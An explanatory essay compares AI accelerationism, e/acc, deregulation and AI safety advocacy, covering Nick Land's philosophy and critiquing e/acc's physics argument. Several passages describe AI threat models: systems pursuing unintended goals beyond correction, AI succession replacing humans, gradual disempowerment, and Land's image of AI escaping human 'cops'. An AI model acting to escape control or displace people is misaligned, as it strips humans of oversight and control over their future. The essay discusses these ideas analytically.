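# Accelerationism and effective accelerationism in the AI debate, and how they differ from deregulation

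## What acceleration, deregulation and AI safety advocacy mean

Accelerationism, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Its best-known version is effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and bases its case on a theory about physics, evolution and markets. Its adherents include Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start it, and a number of Silicon Valley investors. Justen reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that fewer people now identify as e/acc than at its peak in 2024, and that its outlook has been taken up by the "Tech Right", the part of the technology industry that moved towards Donald Trump.

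Deregulationists want fewer or lighter legal rules on AI. They mostly argue that rules cost money, that existing law already covers many harms, and that large firms can use regulation to shut out smaller competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. A deregulationist does not need an opinion about humanity's distant future. Free-market policy scholars, technology investors and much of the Trump administration hold this position today.

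AI safety advocates call for rules, safeguards or a slower pace because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, many staff at the AI company Anthropic, and the nonprofits that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supports.

The word "accelerationism" is older than this debate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises its original meaning as the idea that the only way out of the troubles of capitalism and technology is through them, by intensifying them. The word also appears in news about terrorism, where it refers to militant accelerationists, white supremacists who want to bring about the collapse of society through attacks and then build white ethnostates. The gunman who killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 devoted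 part of his manifesto to the idea. Several analysts think that neo-Nazis picked up the word through online far-right circles that overlapped with readers of the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote about capitalism and intelligent machines. AI accelerationists have little in common with militant accelerationists beyond the name, because they want the technological economy to grow without limit rather than fall apart.

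### What AI safety advocates fear and ask for

AI safety advocates mainly fear losing control of AI. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about in a form that a machine will reliably follow, so a system may end up with goals that its makers did not intend. Such goals are a nuisance in a weak system but might be impossible to correct in one much more capable than its makers. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note that people in this community generally expect continued progress to make uncontrollable agents possible at some point, while many researchers who work on AI's present harms put the chance near zero. Much of the later quarrelling comes from this difference in estimates. Safety advocates use the term "existential risk" for the worst outcomes, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

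If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help to build the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains when this would accelerate progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) If making AI software 10% better improves the research it produces by more than 10%, progress accelerates with every round; if the research improves by less, progress slows and fizzles out. The paper treats acceleration as plausible enough to plan for. It concludes that safety work would have to speed up too, with help from AI, or people would lose the ability to react to new dangers in time. Effective accelerationists hope for a similar loop, in which intelligence and energy use drive each other upwards forever. They and safety advocates therefore often agree that progress may accelerate, but disagree about whether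 that is desirable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower danger, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work that used to require them, even if no AI system rebels. One of its examples is culture. Websites already test many versions of a page to see which one holds attention. AI systems could do the same with stories, slogans and whole ideologies, far faster than people can, and find the ones that spread best whether or not they are good for anybody. This could happen even if every system were trying to please its audience.

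The movement's list of concerns has grown since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Justen, it now includes mass job loss, concentration of power, harm to children and engineered pandemics.

Safety advocates' demands vary widely in strength. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Testing checks, before release, whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. In an audit, outsiders check whether the developer has kept its commitments. Each of these measures may delay a release, but none need stop development.

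Some AI safety advocates want to pause AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for two decades, replied in *Time* magazine that six months was too little and that the world should shut AI development down entirely. Another 2023 text, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were all competing to build the technology.

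The AI safety movement is thus badly split over Anthropic. Some of Yudkowsky's allies consider the company hypocritical for building what it says it fears. Others think that only a careful company at the front of the field can do the necessary research and set standards for its rivals. Most people in the movement are not hostile to technology. In *The devil you know*, Leicht calls them the most pro-technology of the Tech Right's adversaries and finds it puzzling that they are its main target. Accelerationists apply the labels "doomer" and "decel" (short for decelerationist) both to people who want yearly audits and to people who want a worldwide ban.

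### One bill, two opponents

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require every large AI developer to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. Two witnesses speak against it. One, an economist, has calculated that compliance will cost the industry $200 million a year and expects the audits to prevent about $50 million of harm. The other, an accelerationist, has brought no figures because she thinks that intelligence solves every other problem and that slowing its growth is wrong in itself.

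The economist and the accelerationist both oppose AI regulation that day. But if auditors found a way to do the work for $10 million, the economist would have a reason to support the bill, while the accelerationist still would not as long as an audit might delay a new model by a month.

The following year the same legislature considers spending $100 billion of public money on computing for AI, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The economist will probably vote no again for the same reasons as before, because the cost to taxpayers looks larger than the benefit and the biggest firms will be the first to get the money. The accelerationist has a strong reason to vote yes, since more computing brings more intelligence sooner. But she may hesitate, because free markets are close to an article of faith in e/acc and she might believe that badly directed public money will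 slow the industry down in the long run. Even then, she is judging whether the subsidy will make AI arrive earlier, while the economist is judging whether it is worth the price.

A safety advocate who backed the audit bill might support or oppose the subsidy, depending largely on whether the money came with testing requirements or only shortened the time left to prepare.

### Four questions to ask of any position

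Deregulationists mostly see faster AI development as a by-product of freedom. In their view, people who are free to build and sell things produce better medicine, cheaper services and higher wages, and if AI developed slowly under those conditions, there would be nothing to regret. Accelerationists want speed for its own sake or for something very large that depends on it. Some point to the lives that earlier cures would save. The founders of e/acc spoke of following the "will of the universe", by which they meant a physical tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more and more energy. Someone can accept the argument about cures and still think the physics is nonsense.

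Accelerationists and deregulationists also disagree about whether the state should act to speed AI up or just stand back. Someone who wants the government out of the way has no obvious reason to support public data centres or trade policy that favours domestic chips. Politicians often promise both deregulation and state support. According to UnHerd, Vice President JD Vance's speech on AI in Paris in February 2025 promised a single policy that would deregulate heavily, cripple America's adversaries and put American workers at the centre. The last two aims require an active government, and UnHerd interpreted the speech as a compromise among rival factions in the administration.

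The positions also differ on what evidence would justify slowing down. Many deregulationists favour permissionless innovation, which lets people release new technology unless someone shows that it does serious harm. The precautionary principle instead restrains a risky activity until someone shows that it is safe enough. Both allow for evidence but differ over who must supply it. Evidence could also overturn an accelerationist's claim that the danger is small, but not the view that slowing intelligence is wrong in itself. Bristow and colleagues advise people to test disputed claims wherever they can, for instance by measuring how far existing systems raise the risk of bioterrorism. This is sound advice for small, repeated harms. It helps less with a disaster that happens once, and safety advocates argue that proof would then come too late to use.

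People may also settle the matter before they look at evidence. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). Those who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks, not both. One man said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic". Fifty-seven interviews cannot show how common the habit is, but it would explain why the two sides so rarely persuade each other.

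The last question, whether AI should be allowed to replace humanity, divides people most sharply. Verdon, whom Justen quotes, calls himself a post-humanist and holds that intelligence must move to "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues thought that the most ethical thing people could do was to "perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence", and did not mention whether it should be human. Safety advocates are trying to prevent AI succession, the replacement of humans by AI systems as the most powerful beings on Earth, at least where people have not chosen it. Deregulationists usually have no answer ready, because ordinary policy analysts weigh costs and benefits to humans and take humanity's continued existence for granted.

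### More than two camps

People mix these answers, and knowing someone's party does not help much in predicting the mixture. Mehlman and Perault (2024) recall that in the early years of the internet, large majorities of both centrist Democrats and free-market conservatives saw technology as a force for good. That agreement has gone, but the disagreements that followed do not divide neatly by party. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes Republicans who want to limit children's access to chatbots and restrict the building of data centres. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), activists from the old Tea Party movement were protesting against data centres, while New York's Democratic governor had halted new ones for a year.

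Writers who map the debate divide it into different numbers of groups. Schneier counts three in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. *AI discourse analyzed* collected 400,000 posts from about 740 Twitter accounts, used an AI system to summarise each account's opinions, and sorted the summaries into five clusters. These were two groups worried about safety, one that wanted maximum capability, one that championed open-source AI, and one that doubted current methods would get far. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics (whose concerns include bias and discrimination), AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The totals differ because the writers sort by different criteria. Gage considers who funds whom, which a collection of posts cannot show. The writers' own affiliations are also relevant, and Justen discloses that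 his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving.

Gage points out that trackers of election spending divide the political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and that "pro-safety" covers both people who fear a catastrophe and populists who object to who controls AI. In the earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, one camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, another to mean preventing discrimination and a third to mean protecting children, while the Tech Right hears it as regulatory capture in disguise.

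Some critics reject the premise, shared by accelerationists and many safety advocates, that AI is about to become immensely powerful. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) considers it cult-like to believe that superhuman AI will solve humanity's problems and that building it fast is therefore a moral duty. Maréchal also regards this belief as very convenient for companies seeking investors. It is convenient for them, but that doesn't establish whether the forecast about AI's power is right.

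People also change sides. In about 1998 Yudkowsky, then a teenager on a mailing list for technological optimists, declared that reaching the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding) as fast as possible was the temporary definition of good. A few years later he was working on how to make such a machine safe, and he now wants development stopped. His warnings have not always had the effect he intended. Anthis and colleagues point out that people easily shorten a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has described Yudkowsky as critical in the decision to start the company.

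## Nick Land and the first accelerationists

Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, developed the version of accelerationism that later reached Silicon Valley. In his 1994 talk *Meltdown*, he described a machine intelligence that was already taking over the Earth through the market. He welcomed the takeover and expected nothing human to survive it. He had built his theory on the work of left-wing French thinkers who were looking for a way out of capitalism.

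### Deleuze and Guattari's suggestion

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, when the French left was still absorbing the failure of the May 1968 uprising. They wrote that capitalism loosens people and things from their fixed places, a process they called deterritorialization. A family may farm the same fields for centuries because custom requires it. Once land and labour can be bought and sold, the fields go to whoever pays most and the children can leave for the city. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism then ties people down again, for instance with a mortgage or a nationality, and called this reterritorialization.

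Later accelerationists kept returning to one passage of the book, about which path is revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to do the opposite and go further "in the movement of the market". They took the phrase "accelerate the process" from Friedrich Nietzsche, who had used it about the levelling of European man. The passage consists mostly of questions and a "perhaps". In it, Deleuze and Guattari proposed no policy and did not explain how more market would lead to less capitalism.

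Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, finds an older precedent in an 1848 speech by Karl Marx. Marx said he favoured free trade because it drove workers and owners further apart and so "hastens the social revolution". An economist who favours free trade because it makes bread cheaper would have supported the same policy but strongly objected to Marx's reason for it.

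### The Warwick group

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. He and Sadie Plant, who wrote about women and computing, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a loose group of graduate students, artists and philosophers. Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate or amplify themselves through feedback. According to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), the group saw cybernetics as the secret of the universe, at work in genes and markets as much as in computers. Rave music, amphetamines and science fiction were also a large part of the group's life. At a conference in 1996, Land lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry in what one attendee called a "demon voice".

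The group also had political views. According to Prospect, it believed that government, universities and established science were stifling, and that new ideas needed an accelerated culture to break free of them. Many technology investors now hold a milder version of this view.

*Meltdown* is mostly a collage of slogans and cyberpunk scenes, but it contains one forecast that can be checked. Land lists the years in which history crosses a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by dots. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half as long as the one before. Gaps that keep halving add up to a finite total, here 256 + 128 + 64 + … = 512 years, so infinitely many thresholds would be crossed before 2012. The next line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Humanity survived 2012, and it would be generous to count the forecast as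 fulfilled because a neural network won an image-recognition contest that year and set off the present boom in AI.

### Capital as an intelligence

Land set out the theory more soberly in "Teleoplexy", a 2014 essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. The essay starts from saving. Someone who fishes by hand can eat each day's catch, or go hungry for a while to make a net and catch more afterwards. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk called this roundabout production, and capital accumulates from many such detours. Land concludes that technology and economics are a single process, since saving pays for better tools and better tools leave more to save.

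Land thinks that commerce and industry drive each other in a positive feedback loop. Sales pay for machines, the machines make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods attract more buyers. Positive feedback pushes a system further in the direction it is already going, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. A thermostat uses negative feedback, switching the heating off when a room gets too warm to keep the temperature steady. According to Epoch Magazine, Land's account of history treats empires, laws and banks as surface effects of the loop between commerce and industry.

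Most positive feedback soon stops, as when the howl from a loudspeaker reaches the amplifier's limit or a fire runs out of fuel. Land concedes in "Teleoplexy" that explosions can last only in "the most radically anomalous cases". He therefore needs a reason to think that capitalism is such a case, and he offers little beyond the record of the past five centuries. That record is decent evidence of long growth, but it doesn't show whether growth has a ceiling.

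Next Land claims that the loop behaves like an intelligence. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that prices gather knowledge which no single person has. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Markets also favor firms that use machines well, since these firms attract more money and buy more machines. The system thus tests alternatives, keeps what works and improves its own ways of testing. Land coined the word "teleoplexy" for this kind of purpose turned back on itself, in which tools exist to make better tools. He expects prices to steer money into automation and self-improvement until machines design their own successors. Safety researchers describe much the same loop, in which AI speeds up AI research.

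Hayek's point about information is widely accepted, but it doesn't show that a market has aims. Natural selection produced the eye without having a goal, and a market could solve problems in the same way. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on Land's idea of capital as an alien intelligence, credits him with following real tendencies of capitalism. It also finds contradictions in his philosophy that give good reason to doubt whether capital has become independent of human subjectivity. Prices still depend largely on what people want to buy.

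Land knows that the growth of this intelligence is hard to measure. Prices are relative to one another and include guesses about the future, and the markets that would be used to measure the growth are part of the intelligence. He accepts in "Teleoplexy" that research might "disconfirm" his expectation. In this he is more careful than his reputation suggests, but he never gives a quantity that anyone could look up.

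In Land's account, capital is an intelligence and people are its means. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. Ordinary competition drives this process. Wages are a cost, so firms profit by replacing paid workers with machines. Nobody is in charge, and even rich owners are no freer than workers, because an investor who puts anything ahead of profit loses ground to one who doesn't.

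People with quite different sympathies from Land's have reached similar conclusions. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats much the same process as a danger to be averted. The French Marxist Jacques Camatte, whose essay on the decline of humanity Mackay and Avanessian reprint, argued in the 1970s that production now served only capital, which had become independent of human will. He wanted people to abandon industrial society altogether. Camatte and Land agree about what is happening, so the facts alone cannot explain why Land welcomes it. Land gives few reasons, and he treats the question of what kind of future we want as a symptom of attachment to the status quo.

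Land thinks resistance can slow acceleration but will eventually fail. "Teleoplexy" compares regulation to the governor on a steam engine, a secondary device that holds back a more basic force. *Meltdown*, from 1994, uses wilder language. In it, human institutions form a "Human Security System", and artificial intelligence comes into the world as a slave, hunted by "Turing cops". These come from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which a special police force stops AI systems from becoming too capable. Land was therefore portraying people who would restrain AI as police and jailers long before anyone called them doomers.

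Land later argued that attempts to slow the process fail because institutions need time to deliberate and the process keeps shortening the time available. By the time a society has decided to act, it is too late. The argument has some merit, and safety advocates use the same observation to argue for preparing early. But "Teleoplexy" also acknowledges that states and intelligence agencies could change the path of development, and that someone might abort the singularity in the name of a "friendly AI". If so, the outcome is not fixed, and efforts to slow development are not futile.

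### Ideas that make themselves true

The Warwick group also coined the word "hyperstition" for an idea that may begin as fiction but helps to make itself true, because people who believe and spread it act in ways that bring it closer to fact. Gibson's "cyberspace" is an example. He wrote *Neuromancer* on a typewriter and knew little about computers, but programmers and investors read about its shared world of data and set about building something like it.

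Finance works this way every day. A company may be worth billions before its promised product exists, and it can use that valuation to raise the money to make the product. Land notes in "Teleoplexy" that values which exist only as estimates thereby gain power over the present economy. Expectations about AI now move very large sums of money. The New Yorker attributes almost 40 per cent of American economic growth in 2025 to the construction boom around AI. If Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence on the founding of OpenAI, that would be another case.

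Belief in a forecast can also keep it from coming true. In the late 1990s Land was waiting for an apocalypse at the turn of the millennium, when computers that stored years as two digits were supposed to fail. Most kept running, probably in part because the warnings had led companies to repair their software. AI safety advocates hope their own forecasts will likewise help prevent what they predict. Hyperstition is of limited use as a theory because it gives no way to tell in advance which forecasts will come true and which will prevent themselves.

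### Acceleration with a plan

In 2013 Williams and Srnicek, two young political theorists in Britain, tried to separate the idea of acceleration from the market. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* called for "an alternative modernity that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". They thought capitalism had once driven technological progress but was now holding it back. In their view, computers were being used to trade shares faster and sell slightly better phones, while the climate broke down and working hours stayed long.

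Srnicek and Williams were just as impatient with the left, which in their view had retreated into small local projects and protest camps. They wanted the left to take over the infrastructure that capitalism had built, such as logistics networks and economic modelling, and run it for common purposes through planning and collective control. One of their models was Project Cybersyn, which Chile's socialist government used in the early 1970s to try to coordinate state-owned factories by telex and a central computer. A military coup ended the project in 1973. In a later book, Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" and called for full automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income.

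Left accelerationists want both faster technology and a more active state. If a legislature proposed spending $100 billion of public money on computing for AI, they would probably support it and demand that the public own the machines. They could also accept audits of private AI developers, since they do not trust them to set the technology's direction. A deregulationist would oppose nearly everything in the manifesto.

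Land thinks left accelerationism is impossible. He argues that capital is just whatever accelerates society, so anything that kept feeding the acceleration would be capital. He thus settles the matter by definition. If a state-owned laboratory with no shareholders built the most advanced AI in the world, Land could call the laboratory capital, but then the word would no longer imply anything about markets or private ownership, and the argument for leaving technology to them would be gone. Land himself has long admired China, where the state directs a great deal of investment.

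Some of the manifesto's more awkward critics are sympathetic to it. In the same anthology, the artist Patricia Reed compares the economy to a fairground ride that spins people sickeningly fast without taking them anywhere. She would rather call the project "reorientate". She also asks who is supposed to do the accelerating, because the manifesto discusses infrastructure at length but says very little about the people who would have to want these changes. Her complaint is fair, since a plan for the whole economy needs either wide consent or a lot of force.

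Others doubt that speeding up capitalism would weaken it. Reed points out that the system came out of the 2008 financial crisis stronger, as if it fed on turbulence. Lu (2026) takes the opposite view in a talk titled *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* (roughly, "Faster AI may become the perfect detonation point for capitalism"). Lu argues that the American right has hijacked accelerationism since 2018, and that by concentrating chips, models and data in a few companies it may cause the breakdown that the left once hoped for. Mackay and Avanessian say that portraying accelerationists as people who hope for the worst is a caricature. Marx's speech on free trade shows where the caricature came from.

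### The Dark Enlightenment

Land had meanwhile moved to the far right. After a breakdown, he settled in Shanghai in the early 2000s and worked as a journalist and editor of travel guides. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment", a long essay that gave a name and a philosophy to neoreaction, an online movement against democracy and equality. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* names Land and the programmer Curtis Yarvin as the movement's main representatives. Yarvin wants states to become companies, each run by a chief executive instead of an elected government.

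As The New Yorker summarises Land's view, modern politics constantly transfers resources from productive people to unproductive ones, which will end in ruin. On this view, democracy also slows acceleration, because voters want their share now and politicians must give it to them. Land's writing in these years also takes up scientific racism and eugenics, and many of his earlier readers have distanced themselves from him.

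Neoreaction fits badly with Land's theory of the 1990s, because if technology and capital are unstoppable, they shouldn't need a favourable form of government. The philosopher Vincent Lê, who has written a book about Land, traces the change to the financial crisis of 2008, when governments rescued the banks and Land realised that states could slow capitalism far more than he had supposed. That conclusion is sensible, but it turns his prediction into a political programme that opponents might defeat. Ray Brassier, a philosopher who was also at Warwick, complained in 2017 that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff".

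Land values a state run as a company for the freedom it would give to technology, which is very different from supporting ordinary deregulation. Free-market policy scholars want fewer rules within a constitutional state, where courts deal with harms and voters can change their minds. A state run as a company could issue as many rules as its chief executive liked, and residents who objected could only leave, if the state let them.

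Land's audience has grown all the same. The founders of e/acc borrowed his idea of capital as a self-improving force. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* notes that the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint". In February 2026 about a hundred people, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, came to a mansion in San Francisco to welcome him. The New Yorker described the guests as starstruck but unsure about what they were building. The musician Grimes told Land that she felt an urge to make it stop. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

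### Noys's criticism and the replies

The British critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, gave the word its modern philosophical sense. It had already appeared in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science-fiction novel. *A Marxist heresy?* traces Noys's use of it to his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, though The New Yorker dates it to 2008. Noys was attacking the belief that one can escape capitalism by plunging further into it, an escape he said was always promised but never quite reached. He called Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism", meaning that Land had used radical French philosophy to recommend what Margaret Thatcher's government already recommended.

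Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, returned to the subject when hardly anyone on the left still used the name. He thinks the movement was right to challenge the left's fear of technology but merely replaced fear with love. He argues that neither helps anyone understand how a technology works or whom it serves. His main charge is that accelerationism "turns technology from a social reality into a mythic force". People who think of AI as destiny stop asking who controls it. Noys finds the same habit in e/acc, which he says borrows from Land and science fiction and looks forward to merging with technology.

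This criticism is strong against Land, whose theory leaves no room for the question of control, but weaker against Williams and Srnicek, whose central concern was control. Noys tries to extend it to them by tracing both wings of accelerationism back to Nietzsche and a shared preference for myth and will over reason. But objectionable intellectual roots do not refute a proposal for a shorter working week, and Noys admits that his own earlier work shared some of Nietzsche's faults.

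Defenders of the original idea say its critics misunderstood it. Mark Fisher, a member of the Warwick group who became an influential critic of capitalism, wrote that accelerationism "does not mean accelerating any or everything in capitalism willy-nilly". For him, it meant speeding up the processes that capitalism starts and then has to obstruct. Automation, for example, could give people more free time, but under capitalism it more often leaves them with a different job or none. Fisher thought Land was wrong to drop the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory in which capitalism keeps reimposing constraints on people.

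Matt Colquhoun, who blogs as Xenogothic and draws heavily on Fisher, made a similar defence in *Effective Accelerationism* in December 2023. Colquhoun argues that accelerationism was a revolutionary desire to destroy unjust structures, and that e/acc has dropped the revolutionary aim and is "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". The technology executive Garry Tan, whom Colquhoun quotes, described e/acc at about the same time as nonpartisan technological optimism aimed at maximising human abundance. Tan was defending e/acc, but his description fits Colquhoun's fairly well.

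Fisher's reply is faithful to the 1972 text, and it answers the charge that left accelerationists want everything to get worse. It cannot defend Land, who did want the whole process to run. The reply also creates a new problem, because anyone who wants to accelerate only some processes needs a way to choose them. Colquhoun cites the theorist Simon O'Sullivan, who observed that accelerationists had trouble distinguishing their own version of progress from the development of capitalism. Effective accelerationists avoid this problem because they do not try to make the distinction.

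## The physics argument of effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced a movement he called effective accelerationism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members had championed AI safety for years.

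Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who was then working on confidential projects at Google's X laboratory. In a 2026 interview for *Manifold*, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast, he said that he had felt watched at work and wanted a place to think in public, where people would judge his ideas without knowing his credentials. He met the movement's other founders in group audio chats on Twitter. He and one of them, who goes by bayeslord, wrote down the philosophy in the two weeks before he started Extropic, a company that designs computer chips. They published it on 10 July 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

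Left accelerationists had struggled to decide which parts of capitalism should speed up. Verdon and bayeslord thought that physics had already settled the question. Their text is a loose list of points, but the argument in it has six steps:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more energy and turn it into entropy. The universe makes futures in which this happens exponentially more probable.
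2. Life is a case of this process. Living things make copies of themselves because more copies capture more energy, and evolution follows.
3. Intelligence is a faster case. It finds useful patterns within a lifetime instead of over many generations.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many agents. Under capitalism they compete for resources, which go to those most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
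5. Such a system adapts faster when its parts vary more. Central controllers suppress variety, and they cannot understand a complex system well enough to steer it.
6. People should therefore let the process run and help to speed it up, even if intelligence has to leave biological bodies behind.

Verdon told Hsu that the laws of physics are the only fundamental assumptions, and that people can easily hide bad assumptions when they argue in ordinary language. By that standard, the argument depends heavily on whether the physics in its first step is right.

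### What the physics shows

In physics, free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in petrol or sunlight. Entropy roughly measures how widely energy and matter have spread out, and every real use of free energy increases it. In the *Notes*, the claim that the universe favours futures that use a lot of energy rests on the work of the physicist Jeremy England and on the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". That name conflates three separate results, of which the relevant one is the fluctuation theorem that Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s.

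Imagine filming a strand of RNA in warm water while an instrument pulls it open. The sequence of positions in the film is a path, and the film run backwards is the reverse path, which starts where the original ended. Crooks found how the probabilities of the two are related:

P(path) / P(reverse path) = exp(entropy produced / k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number that links the behaviour of single molecules to heat and temperature. If a path produces 10k of entropy, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than its reverse. Everyday events produce far more entropy, which is why nobody sees a broken cup reassemble itself. A single joule of heat released at room temperature, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, adds about 240 billion billion k.

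Crooks's theorem compares the probability of each path only with that of its own reverse, but Verdon and bayeslord read it as a ranking of different futures by how much entropy they produce. Suppose a system can follow either of two paths from the same starting point. The first produces 10k of entropy and has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The second produces 2k and has a probability of 70 per cent. Both can satisfy the theorem if the first path is about 22,000 times likelier than its reverse and the second about seven times likelier than its reverse. The system is still 700 times more likely to take the second path.

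Dividing one equation by the other gives the comparison that e/acc needs:

P(busy) / P(quiet) = [P(reverse of busy) / P(reverse of quiet)] × exp(difference in entropy / k)

The extra 8k of entropy favours the busy path by a factor of about 3,000. But the ratio in brackets, which depends on how easily the system can move along each route, is about one in two million in this example and far outweighs it. Similarly, on a larger scale, burning a can of petrol would produce far more entropy than leaving it alone, but the petrol can sit in a garage for years because nothing has set it alight.

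England used this kind of comparison in the 2010s to ask how lifelike order might begin. He considered a clump of particles in a warm bath that an outside force keeps shaking. To change its arrangement, the clump has to get over an energy barrier, like a ball crossing a ridge to reach the next valley. Absorbing energy from the shaking helps it across, and if it then gives off that energy as heat, it can't easily go back. After many such steps, the clump may end up in an arrangement that looks well suited to the force that shook it. England called this process dissipative adaptation.

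He proposed it as a hypothesis about the origin of life, but whether it happens depends on the material, the barriers and the driving force. Some systems do the opposite. Sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate stays still, which is where the grains absorb the least energy. None of this implies a general physical tendency towards civilisations that burn more fuel.

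Producing entropy doesn't take intelligence. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than the living forest did. Verdon's company is an awkward case for the theory, because he hopes its chips will produce 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. They would then produce much less entropy for the same amount of thinking. Customers might buy so many chips that total energy use rises anyway, but Verdon clearly values the thinking rather than the energy use.

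By 2026 Verdon was putting more weight on persistence, or how long a living system or a civilisation can keep itself going. He measures progress by the free energy a civilisation captures for this purpose, using the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. The scale runs from civilisations that use the energy of a planet to those that use the energy of a galaxy. Verdon also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that living things act to avoid surprises. In Friston's account, they minimise a quantity that measures how badly their model of the world fits what they sense. Friston calls this quantity "free energy" because the mathematics resembles that of thermodynamics, but it is not physical energy. Verdon believes that minimising it goes along with capturing more thermodynamic free energy. When he spoke to Hsu, he was planning peer-reviewed papers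 with people from Friston's laboratory to make that case.

Even some admirers of effective accelerationism consider its physics incomplete. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that people should follow the will of the universe, but says that explaining life and consciousness will probably require new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

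The argument for competition relies on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the theorem's simplest form, selection raises a population's average fitness in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Fitness here means the number of offspring, and variance measures how far individuals differ from the average. Only inherited differences count, and the environment has to stay the same.

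Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0 and the other half 1.2. The average is 1.1 and each half differs from it by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Fisher's theorem then predicts that average fitness will rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. Counting offspring gives the same answer. The fitter half produces 1.2 of every 2.2 offspring, so it makes up about 54.5 per cent of the next generation, and the average rises to about 1.109.

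Verdon and bayeslord apply this to companies, technologies and laws. They argue that if more variety means faster improvement, regulators who reduce variety slow civilisation down. But a population can have more variance simply because some of its members are doing very badly. Suppose the weaker half had a fitness of zero instead of 1.0. The average would be 0.6 and the variance 0.36. Average fitness would then rise by 0.6 in one generation, about 66 times as much as before, because half the population had died without offspring.

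Fisher's theorem also assumes that one failure does not bring down the rest of the population. When a bad restaurant closes, the town eats elsewhere and other cooks learn from the mistake. AI safety advocates worry about a failure that nobody would survive. Suppose a civilisation runs 100 risky experiments a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it. It has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first year, but only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten. Fisher's equation leaves out this risk because it has no term for the end of the population.

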